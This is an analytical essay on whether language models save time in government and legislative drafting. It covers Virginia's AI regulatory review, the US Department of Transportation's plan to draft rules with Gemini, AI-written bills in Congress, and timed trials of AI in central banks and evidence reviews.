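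The objection also applies to some documents more than others. An analyst works out her view while she writes an options paper, so a model's draft could replace much of her thinking. An explanatory note describes clauses the drafter has already settled, although explaining a clause in plain words can still reveal a mistake in it. Ministers and members of Congress have long relied on other people to write their bills and speeches, but those writers have thought about the text and can explain it.

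Junior officials may have the most to lose. The Institute for Government points out that they traditionally build expertise by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which models now do quickly. Officials need that expertise to check a model's work, but the model takes over the tasks that used to build it. The Institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff, having senior officials teach them as law firm partners teach trainees, or sending them to work in frontline services first. It would start with reserved tasks, because they are the easiest to introduce, and pilot the other approaches. An office that does this saves less time now so that it has people who can check the model's drafts in ten years.

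## The case for giving whole tasks to the model

Defenders of automation start with work that needs little judgement. A government may have to sort thousands of consultation responses by theme, or compare every regulation in force with the statute that authorises it. People do this slowly, and two officials may sort the same response differently. If a model does the task at least as well, having an official repeat it costs money and may not improve the result.

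Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, made this argument for Consult, the government's tool for sorting consultation responses. He said that nobody should waste time on something AI can do "quicker and better" (Dunton, 2025, *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*). British officials spend about 75,000 days a year analysing some 500 consultations, and Kyle's department estimated that Consult could save £20 million a year. That is about £270 per day of analysis, probably close to the full cost of an official's time, so the estimate seems to leave little money for checking the tool's output. The department had tried Consult on only one live consultation and wanted more evaluation before a wider launch.

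Sometimes nobody will do the work properly without a model. Virginia law requires agencies to review every regulation every four years. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), agencies used to skip these reviews or approve the old rules without real analysis. Governor Glenn Youngkin created the office to cut regulation, so it had a reason to judge earlier reviews harshly. But if it is even partly right, a model that makes some mistakes could still improve on what happened before. The argument is stronger when agencies are short of staff, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that the next US administration may have a lot to do and fewer people to do it.

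### Virginia's search for rules to cut

In July 2025 Youngkin ordered an AI review of all of Virginia's regulations and guidance documents. The state hired Vulcan Technologies, a startup only a few months old, on a three-month, $150,000 contract, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025).

Vulcan's software first collects the regulations, state and federal law, and court decisions, and splits them into separate provisions. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps without a new prompt for each, then match each regulation to the statute that authorises it. They check whether the statute mandates a requirement or leaves it to the agency's discretion, and look for contradictions and duplicates. For example, an agency might charge a $300 fine where the statute sets $200, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, said in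 Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). The tool can also compare Virginia's rules with those of neighbouring states. Finally, it drafts possible changes.

Virginia automated the reading and comparing but left the decisions to people. Each agency receives a report and decides what to cut, and state law generally requires public notice and a chance to comment before a regulation changes. According to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025), Reeve Bull, who ran the Office of Regulatory Management, agreed that policymakers must make all final decisions. He also told VPM News that the teams involved could be much smaller. None of these accounts names the language model that Vulcan used.

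By January 2026 Virginia had "streamlined" 35.7% of its regulatory requirements, most of them without the tool. Agencies had already reached 26.8% when Youngkin launched the pilot, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), and Bull confirmed that they did so without AI. The remaining nine percentage points represent about 30,000 requirements, but the Office of Regulatory Management doesn't say how many of those cuts began with a suggestion from the tool.

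The percentage is also a loose measure. A requirement is anything a regulation says people "shall" or "must" do, and agencies received partial credit for relaxing one. When a licensing board cut cosmetologists' compulsory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it earned a third of the credit it would have earned for removing the requirement. The housing department earned credit for changes that made a new house about $24,000 cheaper to build. Cary Coglianese warned VPM News that people may no longer read a quarter or more of a rulebook's pages, so deleting them may bring little economic benefit.

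The tool scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and usually suggested shortening it by 10% to 50%. Agencies cut the total length by half, but the Office of Regulatory Management attributes this almost entirely to deleting whole documents that were outdated or unnecessary. Many agencies wanted to act on more of the tool's suggestions but ran out of time. The model could evidently process the documents much faster than officials could decide what to do about them. The office also warns, without giving an error rate, that such tools tend to raise false alarms when a regulation doesn't cite all the statutes behind it, because the tool then has to search all of state and federal law.

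The programme ended on 30 June 2026, when Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded his order and all guidance about the pilot. Her own order, the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), sends a typical proposed regulation to the attorney general's office, the budget department, a cabinet secretary and finally the governor's chief of staff. It doesn't explain why she ended the pilot, and it doesn't forbid agencies to use AI.

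### A federal rule in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation wants a model to write the rules themselves. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into the department's version of Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

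The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. "We want good enough," he said. Writing a complex rule can otherwise take months or years.

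These are targets. The only product ProPublica could identify was an unpublished draft rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. ProPublica doesn't give the version of Gemini. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Those losses make a fast drafting tool more attractive but leave fewer people who could spot mistakes in its drafts.

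Federal agencies have taken automation further in sorting public comments, which is closer to the high-volume work its defenders have in mind. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, according to a news summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

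### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring all federal and local laws together and use AI to link them to court rulings, government procedures and public services. In a statement published by the Dubai Media Office, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the system would track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes. The law firm Akin Gump, in *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), describes the plan as using AI to write new laws as well as revise old ones.

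The UAE government hopes to shorten the legislative process by up to 70%, according to the radio station Dubai Eye. The following month the cabinet's secretariat presented the system to more than 120 officials (UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025). Al Ahdal (2025), in *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, expects people to keep overseeing the system. That oversight could range from rewriting each draft to only signing it, and the more people rewrite, the less the country has automated.

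If the system works as planned, it would do much more than draft. To propose an amendment based on a law's effects, a model also has to classify some of those effects as problems. Suppose it finds that a law on well testing slightly raises rents and slightly reduces lead poisoning. Someone has to decide whether the reduction in lead poisoning is worth the higher rents, and more data on rents and lead can't settle that question.

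### What better and cheaper models change

Defenders of automation can fairly object that much of the evidence against it comes from old models. A 2024 model's error rate is a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 will perform. The New Zealand prototype that had trouble with whole bills in 2025, for example, used models much smaller than the best available today. The tools also improved quickly in Virginia, where the Office of Regulatory Management considered AI early in Youngkin's term, which began in 2022, but only found it good enough in early 2025. The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen steeply, so an office can now afford to run a long document through a model several times and compare the answers.

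A human reviewer's time has not become cheaper in the same way. As models get cheaper, review becomes a larger share of the total cost, and managers have more reason to ask what it achieves. A simple calculation shows when it is worth paying for:

cost of review < p × q × L

The expected benefit of reviewing a model's output is p × q × L, where p is the chance that the output contains a serious fault, q is the chance that a reviewer catches it, and L is the harm the fault would otherwise do. Suppose a model puts 5% of consultation responses under the wrong theme, a reviewer would correct half of these, and each mistake does £4 of harm. Review is then worth £0.10 a response, so the office should skip it if it costs £1 a response.

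Now suppose a draft safety rule has the same 5% chance of a serious fault and reviewers would again catch half, but a fault does $20 million of harm. Review is worth $500,000, so an agency should pay $100,000 for it. If a better model reduces the chance of a fault to 0.5%, the same review is worth only $50,000, which is less than it costs. These figures are invented, but they show why the harm matters as much as the error rate, and why better models could eventually justify automating even some legal drafting.

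Knowing p is difficult. Even if an earlier model made many mistakes, the new one may make many or few, so an agency has to test the current model on its own kind of work and repeat the test when it changes models. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent. If a model misreads every response from one group of tenants, the harm could be far greater than £4 a response because the minister may never learn what that group thinks.

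### The cost of a faulty rule

Transportation rules help keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, told ProPublica that using Gemini to write them was like having a high school intern do it, and that "people are going to get hurt". A faulty rule could also lead to years of litigation, which would outweigh a few weeks saved on the first draft.

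One reply is that human drafters make mistakes too, and that a slow process also harms people. If a better braking standard would save lives, more people die with every month that drafting delays it. A proposed rule also normally goes through White House review and public comment, so Gemini's first draft wouldn't become law directly.

This reply is strongest when an urgent rule still needs a drafter and the later reviewers have enough time. But Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules. If the department produces many more drafts with fewer attorneys, each draft will probably get less attention, and reviewers may already trust a machine's work too readily. In the calculation above, q falls just as the agency comes to depend on it. Coglianese sensibly suggested to VPM News that scrutiny of a model should increase with the seriousness of its effects. By that standard, shortening a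 guidance document needs much less checking than rewriting a pipeline rule.

### An agency's duty to give reasons

American agencies have to explain why they made a rule, and courts can overturn it as "arbitrary and capricious" if the explanation is missing or doesn't hold up. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that an agency using a language model must therefore explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. Simply approving the output of a tool known to make mistakes would fail the test. Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

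The reasons an agency gives must also be the ones it acted on. A model can quickly write a plausible justification for almost any rule, including one that officials chose for a different reason or barely considered. The preamble may therefore be the riskiest part of a rule to automate, because it is where the agency explains its decision and responds to the public's comments. One employee recalled the presenter at the Department of Transportation dismissing most of the text in the preambles to its rules as "word salad".

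Defenders of automation can answer that agency heads seldom write rules themselves. Staff draft the reasons and the head adopts them, so the head could presumably adopt reasons that a model drafted. This seems right if someone with authority has actually weighed those reasons. Staff who write a rule can also tell the head which arguments they rejected, and someone still has to think those arguments through when a model writes the rule.

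How much thinking is left for officials depends on the change. When a statute sets a $200 fine and an agency charges $300, the statute is reason enough for the correction, and an official can confirm it in minutes. Vulcan's tool also looks for requirements that no statute demands. An agency still needs a reason to repeal one of these, because the legislature may have left the matter to the agency so that it could impose such requirements.

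### Whose views the model repeats

Ryan Calo worries that models will steer drafters towards past practice. This matters less when the task is to find regulations that contradict a statute, because the aim is conformity with existing law. It matters more for new legislation, or when a model proposes new policy, as the UAE's system is supposed to do.

A model may also favour groups that publish a lot. Trade associations produce reports, model bills and detailed comments, while tenants who drink from private wells mostly don't, so a model has probably learned the associations' arguments better. Monique Priestley told McQue she worries that an AI company could deliberately shape its model's answers to suit its own interests in legislation. But when she asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence that the technology was risky. Human officials also hear more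 from trade associations than from tenants, and a model is at least easier to test. An agency can give several models the same material and compare the results, as Coglianese recommends.

Testing several models won't correct a bias in the question they are given. Virginia used Vulcan's tool to look for rules to cut, not for dangers that no rule covered, though Jones told Reason that the tool is "neutral" and works like "an administrative lawyer in a box". At the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's conference, the economist Michael Mandel doubted that comparing states could show whether stricter or looser rules are better, because someone first has to decide what a good outcome is. Bull replied that if a state with looser rules has no complaints and no evidence of harm, a stricter state has good reason to review its own rules.

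Flagging rules that differ from those in other states is a reasonable way to choose which rules to review, but it can fail for rules that reveal harms. Suppose four states let landlords leave their wells untested and a fifth requires a yearly test. The four may have no complaints and no evidence of lead poisoning because nobody there has tested the water. A tool that compares the five states would then flag the yearly test, the only one of the five rules that could have uncovered lead in the water.

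## The case that AI drafts move work onto expert checkers

Sceptics of AI drafting mostly accept that a language model saves its user time. They object that someone else has to find and correct the faults in the draft, and that nobody subtracts that person's hours from the time saved.

Suppose a congressional aide normally spends three hours on a note explaining what her boss wants, and legislative counsel spend ten hours turning it into a bill. With a chatbot, she produces a complete draft in half an hour, but counsel need 14 hours to repair it. The aide saves two and a half hours, while the total rises from 13 hours to 14.5. Because drafts now take her so little time, she may also send two instead of one, and counsel would then spend 28 hours on her requests. These numbers are invented, but aides do have an incentive to shift work this way, because the House Office of the Legislative Counsel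 has its own budget and the aide's office pays for none of the extra hours.

### What officials told Politico

In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were writing bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers in the House office that checks them couldn't keep up. This account comes from The Next Web's summary of his report, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. One person told him that the office spends more time fixing AI drafts than it would take to write the bills from scratch. Four staffers involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House. The summary doesn't include the model versions or the dates when the drafts arrived.

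Many of the mistakes involve a single word or number. A bill can provide money through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI will miss the differences between them. Suppose a member wants to give landlords $200 towards a well test. A landlord who pays tax at 22% gets the full $200 from a credit, but a $200 deduction saves only $44. A landlord who owes no tax gets nothing from the deduction and would need a grant or a refundable credit.

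Someone else who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called wrong references to existing statutes "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

Charlotte Lee, of the software company Granicus, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while counsel can't use commercial AI products, which she called "a complete incongruency". The House has made at least one exception, authorising a group of the office's staff to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot for uses such as legal research.

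### How good the evidence is

No timing study supports the claim about repairs, and it seems to come from one anonymous person. The Next Web attributes it to someone who has advised the office on AI, while Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* attributes it to a congressional staffer. Neither describes the speaker as one of the attorneys who make the repairs. Attorneys may also remember the terrible AI drafts but never learn that a good one came from a model. One staffer told Politico that colleagues often keep quiet about using AI. A proper test would randomly assign policies to reach attorneys as either AI drafts or plain notes, and record the hours until each bill was ready.

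Warren Burke, who now heads the office, was more cautious in his March 2026 testimony to Congress. He wrote that text from outside the office, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He also wrote that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, so he was still expecting the extra work. If lobbyists' drafts are also slow to fix, a model's draft adds work only when it replaces something easier to use, such as a note or a phone call, or when nobody would have made the request without it.

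Politico reported that no bill voted on in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is reassuring about the law, but it is weak evidence against the claim that AI drafts take up counsel's time. A year earlier, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) reported that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, while members introduced only 10,564. An attorney could therefore spend a week repairing an AI draft that never reached a vote. And if counsel catch the errors, the statutes will look fine however long the repairs took.

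### Whether AI explains the workload

The office was under strain before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This table combines figures from Burke's 2025 testimony. The staffing figures are for the second year of each Congress.

| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Attorneys | Average experience in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 |
| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 |
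| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 |

Nearly three-quarters of the growth in bills came before the 118th Congress, so AI can't explain most of it. The office hired about as fast as the number of bills grew, but it is short of experienced attorneys. By the first year of the current Congress, 58% of its 78 attorneys had served for less than ten years, compared with 40% in 2018. The office also has more amendments to prepare. It prepared 21,484 in the 118th Congress, 46% more than eight years earlier.

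Politico and Gizmodo cited a 72% rise in requests to the office in 2025 compared with 2023. That figure covers only the first 60 days of each Congress, when requests rose from 3,271 to 5,623. Over the first 13 months they rose by 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to Burke's 2026 testimony. If he counted requests in the same way both times, the office received about 6% fewer requests in the remaining 11 months than in the same period two years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a large increase in AI-written requests in 2025. The early rise may have had a political cause, since one party had just won the presidency and both chambers, unlike in 2023.

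High demand may have other causes. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), which wants more money for the office, points to the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024. Since then, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has more reason to spell out what it means.

However, these figures measure requests, not hours. The same number of requests could create far more work for the office if each one took longer. The 13-month count also ends about six months before Politico's report, and more staff may have begun using AI since then. Hershowitz expects the volume to get much worse. The Next Web reports a similar problem in software security, where someone filed 55 vulnerabilities within days and AI had made up 54 of them.

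### Why a polished draft can be worse than a rough note

Legislative counsel need to know what a bill is for, and they often can't learn this from a finished clause. The well-testing amendment, for example, would go into an Act that defines a landlord as someone who lets three or more homes. From the amendment alone, counsel can't tell whether someone left out small landlords deliberately, perhaps as a compromise, or by accident. They could tell from a scribbled note such as "landlords to test old wells, esp. single cottages", even though it is much worse writing.

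Legislative drafters complained about officials sending them suggested text before language models came into use. *From policy to legislation part II* (2016), a blog post for policy officers, lists two common errors in drafting instructions: not thinking through the whole policy, and trying to write the provisions oneself. A chatbot makes it easy to make both errors at once. In *The Dialogue Between Drafters and Instructing Officials*, a Canadian conference paper, a drafter particularly dislikes receiving suggested text without an explanation of its purpose.

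An aide who drafted a bill with AI may not be able to tell counsel what a clause is for. Staff who draft this way aren't forced to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, another summary of the Politico story. A lobbyist who wrote a clause usually had a reason for it and could explain it on the phone. If a model wrote the clause, nobody may ever have decided what it should do, and counsel then have to get someone to decide before they can fix the text.

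Good phrasing also doesn't shorten the check by much. To confirm that a draft has no mistakes, counsel have to work out the policy, read the existing law and compare both with the draft, which is much of the work of writing the bill themselves. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but counsel will still have to do this work until they have good reason to trust its drafts.

Congress used to settle tax policy before anyone wrote legal text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the methods of Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members might first agree on the concepts in a committee meeting. Hussey then questioned staff closely about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the provisions. Ballou's question about credits and deductions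 would have come up before drafting began.

In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began requiring legislative language before its meetings, and outside groups later supplied more of it. TaxProf Blog therefore says AI may be the last stage of a long decline in expertise, in which a chatbot lets an office skip the conversation with an expert altogether. It also suggests staff could use a model as one tool in that conversation, going back and forth between the policy and the text. For example, an aide could ask a model to question her about a tax proposal as Hussey would have, then bring her answers to counsel. That would take her longer than asking the model for a bill, but it would probably save counsel time.

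### Giving counsel their own tools

One response to Lee's complaint is to let counsel use AI too. They already have the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. When it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, which is why Hershowitz says it doesn't hallucinate.

This should help catch references to provisions that don't exist. It would probably help less with the faulty fine for missing rent books, because the bill cited a real subsection and the software can't detect that the drafter meant the next one. A language model might flag a fine for rent books as odd in a bill about water. Counsel still couldn't use it to find out whether the member wants a credit or a grant if the member hasn't decided.

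In the UK, specialists who draft for members of Parliament already have access to a model. On 22 April 2026, Nick Smith answered a parliamentary question on behalf of the House of Commons Commission about whether Commons officials had used AI to help draft legislation in the previous 12 months. He said that staff in the Public Bill Office have training, guidance and other resources for drafting members' bills and amendments, including Copilot Chat. If one of them drafts an amendment with Copilot, the person who saves time on the writing also has to check it, so the extra work doesn't move to a colleague.

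Smith couldn't say whether this happens, because the Commons keeps no record of Copilot use. Five months earlier, in an answer about all parliamentary officials, Smith (2025), in *House of Commons*, listed taking minutes, summarising information and analysing data among the frequent uses. The April answer also doesn't cover drafts that members write with their own chatbots and bring to the office. It says that a member takes responsibility for a bill or amendment by presenting or tabling it. Representative Norma Torres similarly says that responsibility in the US House "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". But even when a member accepts full responsibility for a draft, counsel may still have to spend two days repairing it.

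### Asking for instructions, and paying for more lawyers

Another remedy is to ask officials for instructions instead of draft text, as British and Australian drafting offices already do. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) expects officials to make a genuine attempt to solve the policy problem before they instruct a drafter, and then to explain the solution clearly.

In January 2026 the UK government published *Legislative drafting: a fictional example*, a model set of instructions about fizzy pineapple drinks. It begins in ordinary prose with studies suggesting that the drinks may harm some consumers, then explains that the government considers the evidence too weak to justify restricting sales. A drafter who reads this knows not to write a reporting duty so heavy that shops stop selling the drinks, which she couldn't learn from a finished clause about reporting.

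The House office would find it harder to insist on instructions because members of Congress don't have to use it, whereas government departments have to go through the drafters in London. By April 2025 it had also created a "formatting only" track for clients who have their own text and want it laid out correctly without legal review. Burke introduced the track to save attorneys' time for requests that need them, and he didn't connect it with AI. But an aide with a chatbot draft could use it to get a professional-looking bill that no attorney has checked for legal errors. That would save counsel time, but committee staff or eventually a court might have to deal with any mistakes.

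More money would help, but slowly, because the attorneys who know a field of law best also have to train the new ones in it. Burke calls this a "training bottleneck". He asked for $18.4 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and 93% of the office's spending goes on staff. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office was taking on 11 attorneys instead of the usual four to six, and chose four who had worked there before because they could start immediately and train others. Burke also hoped to create a team of two or three who could move each week to wherever the backlog was worst.

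Heavy workloads also limit the time counsel have to teach congressional staff, which they do mainly by drafting bills with them. If repairing AI drafts takes that time, staff will learn less about drafting and may depend more on chatbots. Training could interrupt this cycle. Wilson (2026) found that congressional staff were unsure what uses of AI their rules permit, and asked for $1 million for an office to train members and staff, about a twentieth of the drafting office's budget request. The training would reach people before they send a draft.

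### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making when the legislature makes laws, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Laws made in violation of the amendment would be invalid. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and Krell told NPR that she doesn't want an outright ban on AI in drafting. Two-thirds of each chamber and then the voters would have to approve the amendment.

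Krell didn't explain who would determine this or how. In 2024, Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. A court applying Krell's rule to such a bill would have to work out which choices were the legislator's and which he accepted from the model. Ryan Calo told NPR that a law against using AI needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. The penalty also seems harsh, because people who relied on a good law could lose its protection because of how someone wrote it.

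Cary Coglianese shares some of Krell's concern. He thinks legislators who rely too much on AI might stop thinking problems through and start to leave their decisions to it. But he also suggests AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Legislators already adopt bills from lobbyists with few changes. Krell's rule would apply to a member who accepted a chatbot's choices without thought, but apparently not to one who did the same with a trade association's bill.

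The amendment would also do little to reduce the work of checking. A legislator who made every policy decision herself and then had a chatbot write the clauses would presumably comply with it, but a lawyer would still have to find the wrong references in her draft.

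## Does the time saved survive checking and revision?

A language model saves time on a document only if the work it creates takes less time than the work it replaces. Suppose people spend time P on prompting, C on checking and R on repairs, and would need time D to write the document without a model. The model saves time when:

P + C + R < D

A measure of time saved has to include everyone's time, even that of an attorney in the House drafting office who repairs a draft she never asked for. The finished document also has to be as good as the one it replaces, because lowering quality can save time too.

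Users also throw some drafts away. If a share s of the drafts is usable and an analyst writes the other documents herself from scratch, the model saves time when:

(P + C) / s + R < D

Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a summary without a model. With one, she spends 5 minutes prompting, 15 checking and 10 correcting the draft, so she saves half an hour. If she discards the draft after checking it and writes the summary herself, she loses 20 minutes. Her average saving therefore falls to 5 minutes if she discards half the drafts, and she loses about 3 minutes per summary if she can use only one in three.

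Hardly any study of government work measures all of these quantities. In the most reliable studies, researchers randomly assign who gets a model, time everyone, and have graders mark the results without knowing who used it. A timed comparison of two people is weaker, because one of them may be faster anyway. Diaries and surveys are weaker still, because users have to guess how long the work would have taken without the model. The best-known figures, such as the British government's 26 minutes saved a day, come from surveys.

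### Experiments in two central banks

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, ran a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff chose either a document task or a data task and took a short baseline test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the main task.

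In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances and governance. Such reports can run to 100 pages. Two graders marked each answer from 0 to 4. In the data task, staff answered questions about a large insurance dataset, and graders compared the answers with the correct figures. None of the graders knew who had used AI.

| Task | Measure | With GPT-4o | Without |
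|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Average mark out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Documents | Minutes | 33 | 50 |
| Data | Average mark out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data | Minutes | 33.5 | 32.5 |

With GPT-4o, the document answers were 17% better and took 34% less time. The data answers were 12% worse, and the difference in time was not statistically significant.

The document task meets the break-even condition for the person doing it, since the 33 minutes include prompting and any checking they chose to do. Fitzpatrick and colleagues think the true saving may be larger, because many participants compared the tool's answers with the report and some experimented with it out of curiosity. However, a third of the users who answered a follow-up survey had submitted the tool's answers directly, and a mark of 2.21 out of 4 is mediocre. A supervisor would have to improve many of these answers before relying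 on them, and nobody timed that work. The saving would disappear only if the AI-assisted answers took the supervisor 17 minutes longer to correct than the others, which seems unlikely because they were better on average.

The gain in quality is less certain than the gain in time. The graders gave low marks to bare yes-or-no answers, and at least a quarter of the staff without AI gave such an answer on two questions. Fewer than 5% of the GPT-4o users did, because the tool tends to write at length. Part of the improvement may reflect fuller answers rather than better understanding. GPT-4o also helped most when the answer was in one section of the report. Its users did worse on questions that required gathering information from the whole document, which is closer to what a policy analyst does.

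The data task shows that the benefit of using a model depends heavily on how well staff can work without it. Staff without GPT-4o had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, and many of those who chose this task were data specialists. They therefore had little time to save and few mistakes to avoid. Models have become much better at data analysis since GPT-4o, so the results for this task are probably the most outdated in the trial.

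The trial has other weaknesses. Participants reported their own times, about a quarter dropped out, and the tools sometimes failed for up to three hours. If people dropped out because the tools weren't helping them, the results are too favourable.

In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) describe a similar experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia, which found large improvements in quality and efficiency for most participants. Their abstract doesn't name the model. They found that AI was less effective for routine work, whereas in Ireland it helped most with simpler questions. The two results may be compatible, because looking up a fact in a long report can be simple without being routine.

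Many other experiments took place in laboratories. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that they reliably show faster writing but not always better writing, and that their settings often lack realism. It also describes "passive pasting", in which people submit a model's text with little or no change. This finishes a laboratory task quickly because nobody will later ask for the source of a figure. In a government office, somebody would still have to check the text, so these experiments can measure P and D well but miss much of C and R.

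### The same evidence review, done twice

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company that began as a government unit, carried out the same evidence review twice between January and March 2024, on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One junior researcher worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two tools for finding research papers, Elicit and Consensus. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the hours each researcher spent on every stage.

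| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | 19 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 14 |
| *First draft* | *99.5* | *63.5* | *36* |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | −8.75 |
| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** | **27.25** |

At the first draft, the researcher using AI was 36 hours ahead. But her draft was weaker and needed 8.75 more hours of revision, which used up about a quarter of the lead. The final time saving was 23%. Her revisions would have had to take just over 54 hours, twice as long as they did, to cancel it. She also spent four of her scanning hours choosing the tools, which she wouldn't need to do again for a second review.

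These figures include only the two researchers' hours. Senior staff at the company and in two government departments also read the drafts and suggested improvements, and Egan and colleagues don't report how long that took. If five reviewers had each spent an extra five and a half hours on the weaker draft, no time would have been saved. That much seems unlikely for one report, but an extra hour or two each is plausible.

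The reviewers found the AI-assisted draft wordy and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It summarised individual studies well but connected them poorly. The reviewers knew which draft was written with AI, and several were more suspicious of it, so some of the extra revision may have come from their suspicion rather than from faults in the text.

Egan and colleagues judged the two finished reviews similar in quality. Four of the six mechanisms in each review were alike, as were two of the three conclusions. But one review drew on 20 studies and the other on 22, and only four studies appeared in both. The AI-assisted review had more studies about the UK (11 against 4), but also more from before 2010 (8 against 1). They attribute the low overlap partly to the search tools and partly to the researchers' own judgement. A department that saves 27 hours this way may not get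 an equivalent review, because different studies can lead to different advice.

With only one researcher on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the difference between the two people. If researchers without AI usually take anywhere from 90 to 145 hours over a review like this, the tools might have saved nothing, and the second researcher might just be quick. Two researchers without AI might also have had only four studies in common. The comparison does show that someone could finish an acceptable review in 90.5 hours with the tools of early 2024, and it shows where the hours went. To estimate a typical saving, the company would have to repeat the exercise with many researchers and topics. Egan and colleagues also suggest giving both sides the same set of papers, which would isolate the effect of AI on analysis and writing.

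### Nineteen reviews for the Foreign Office

In May 2026, Avis, Ball and colleagues published a larger test of AI in evidence reviews, *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*. Ten researchers took part between October 2024 and April 2025, and the test covered three tools and 19 outputs of Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a programme that writes quick research summaries for the British Foreign Office. The paper doesn't name the tools, but one was a chat assistant that used models such as GPT-4.

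The researchers rated the tools as "ideal" for only four of the 19 outputs, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. In the last of three polls, they gave the tools an average of 4 out of 5 for speed and 2.9 for quality. But there were concerns about how long it took to engage with the tools, and nobody timed the work, so the study can't show whether any of the 19 outputs met the break-even condition.

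The rules of the test probably explain part of the disappointing result. For legal and confidentiality reasons, researchers were not allowed to upload documents, and they had to write the reviews themselves. They used the chat assistant mainly to learn about a topic and clarify the question, and they used the second tool for searching and screening as well as for these tasks. In the comparison by Egan and colleagues, finding and selecting studies took 30 hours with AI and 33 without. Nearly all the saving came from analysis and writing, where the researcher could give Claude whole papers and ask it for drafts.

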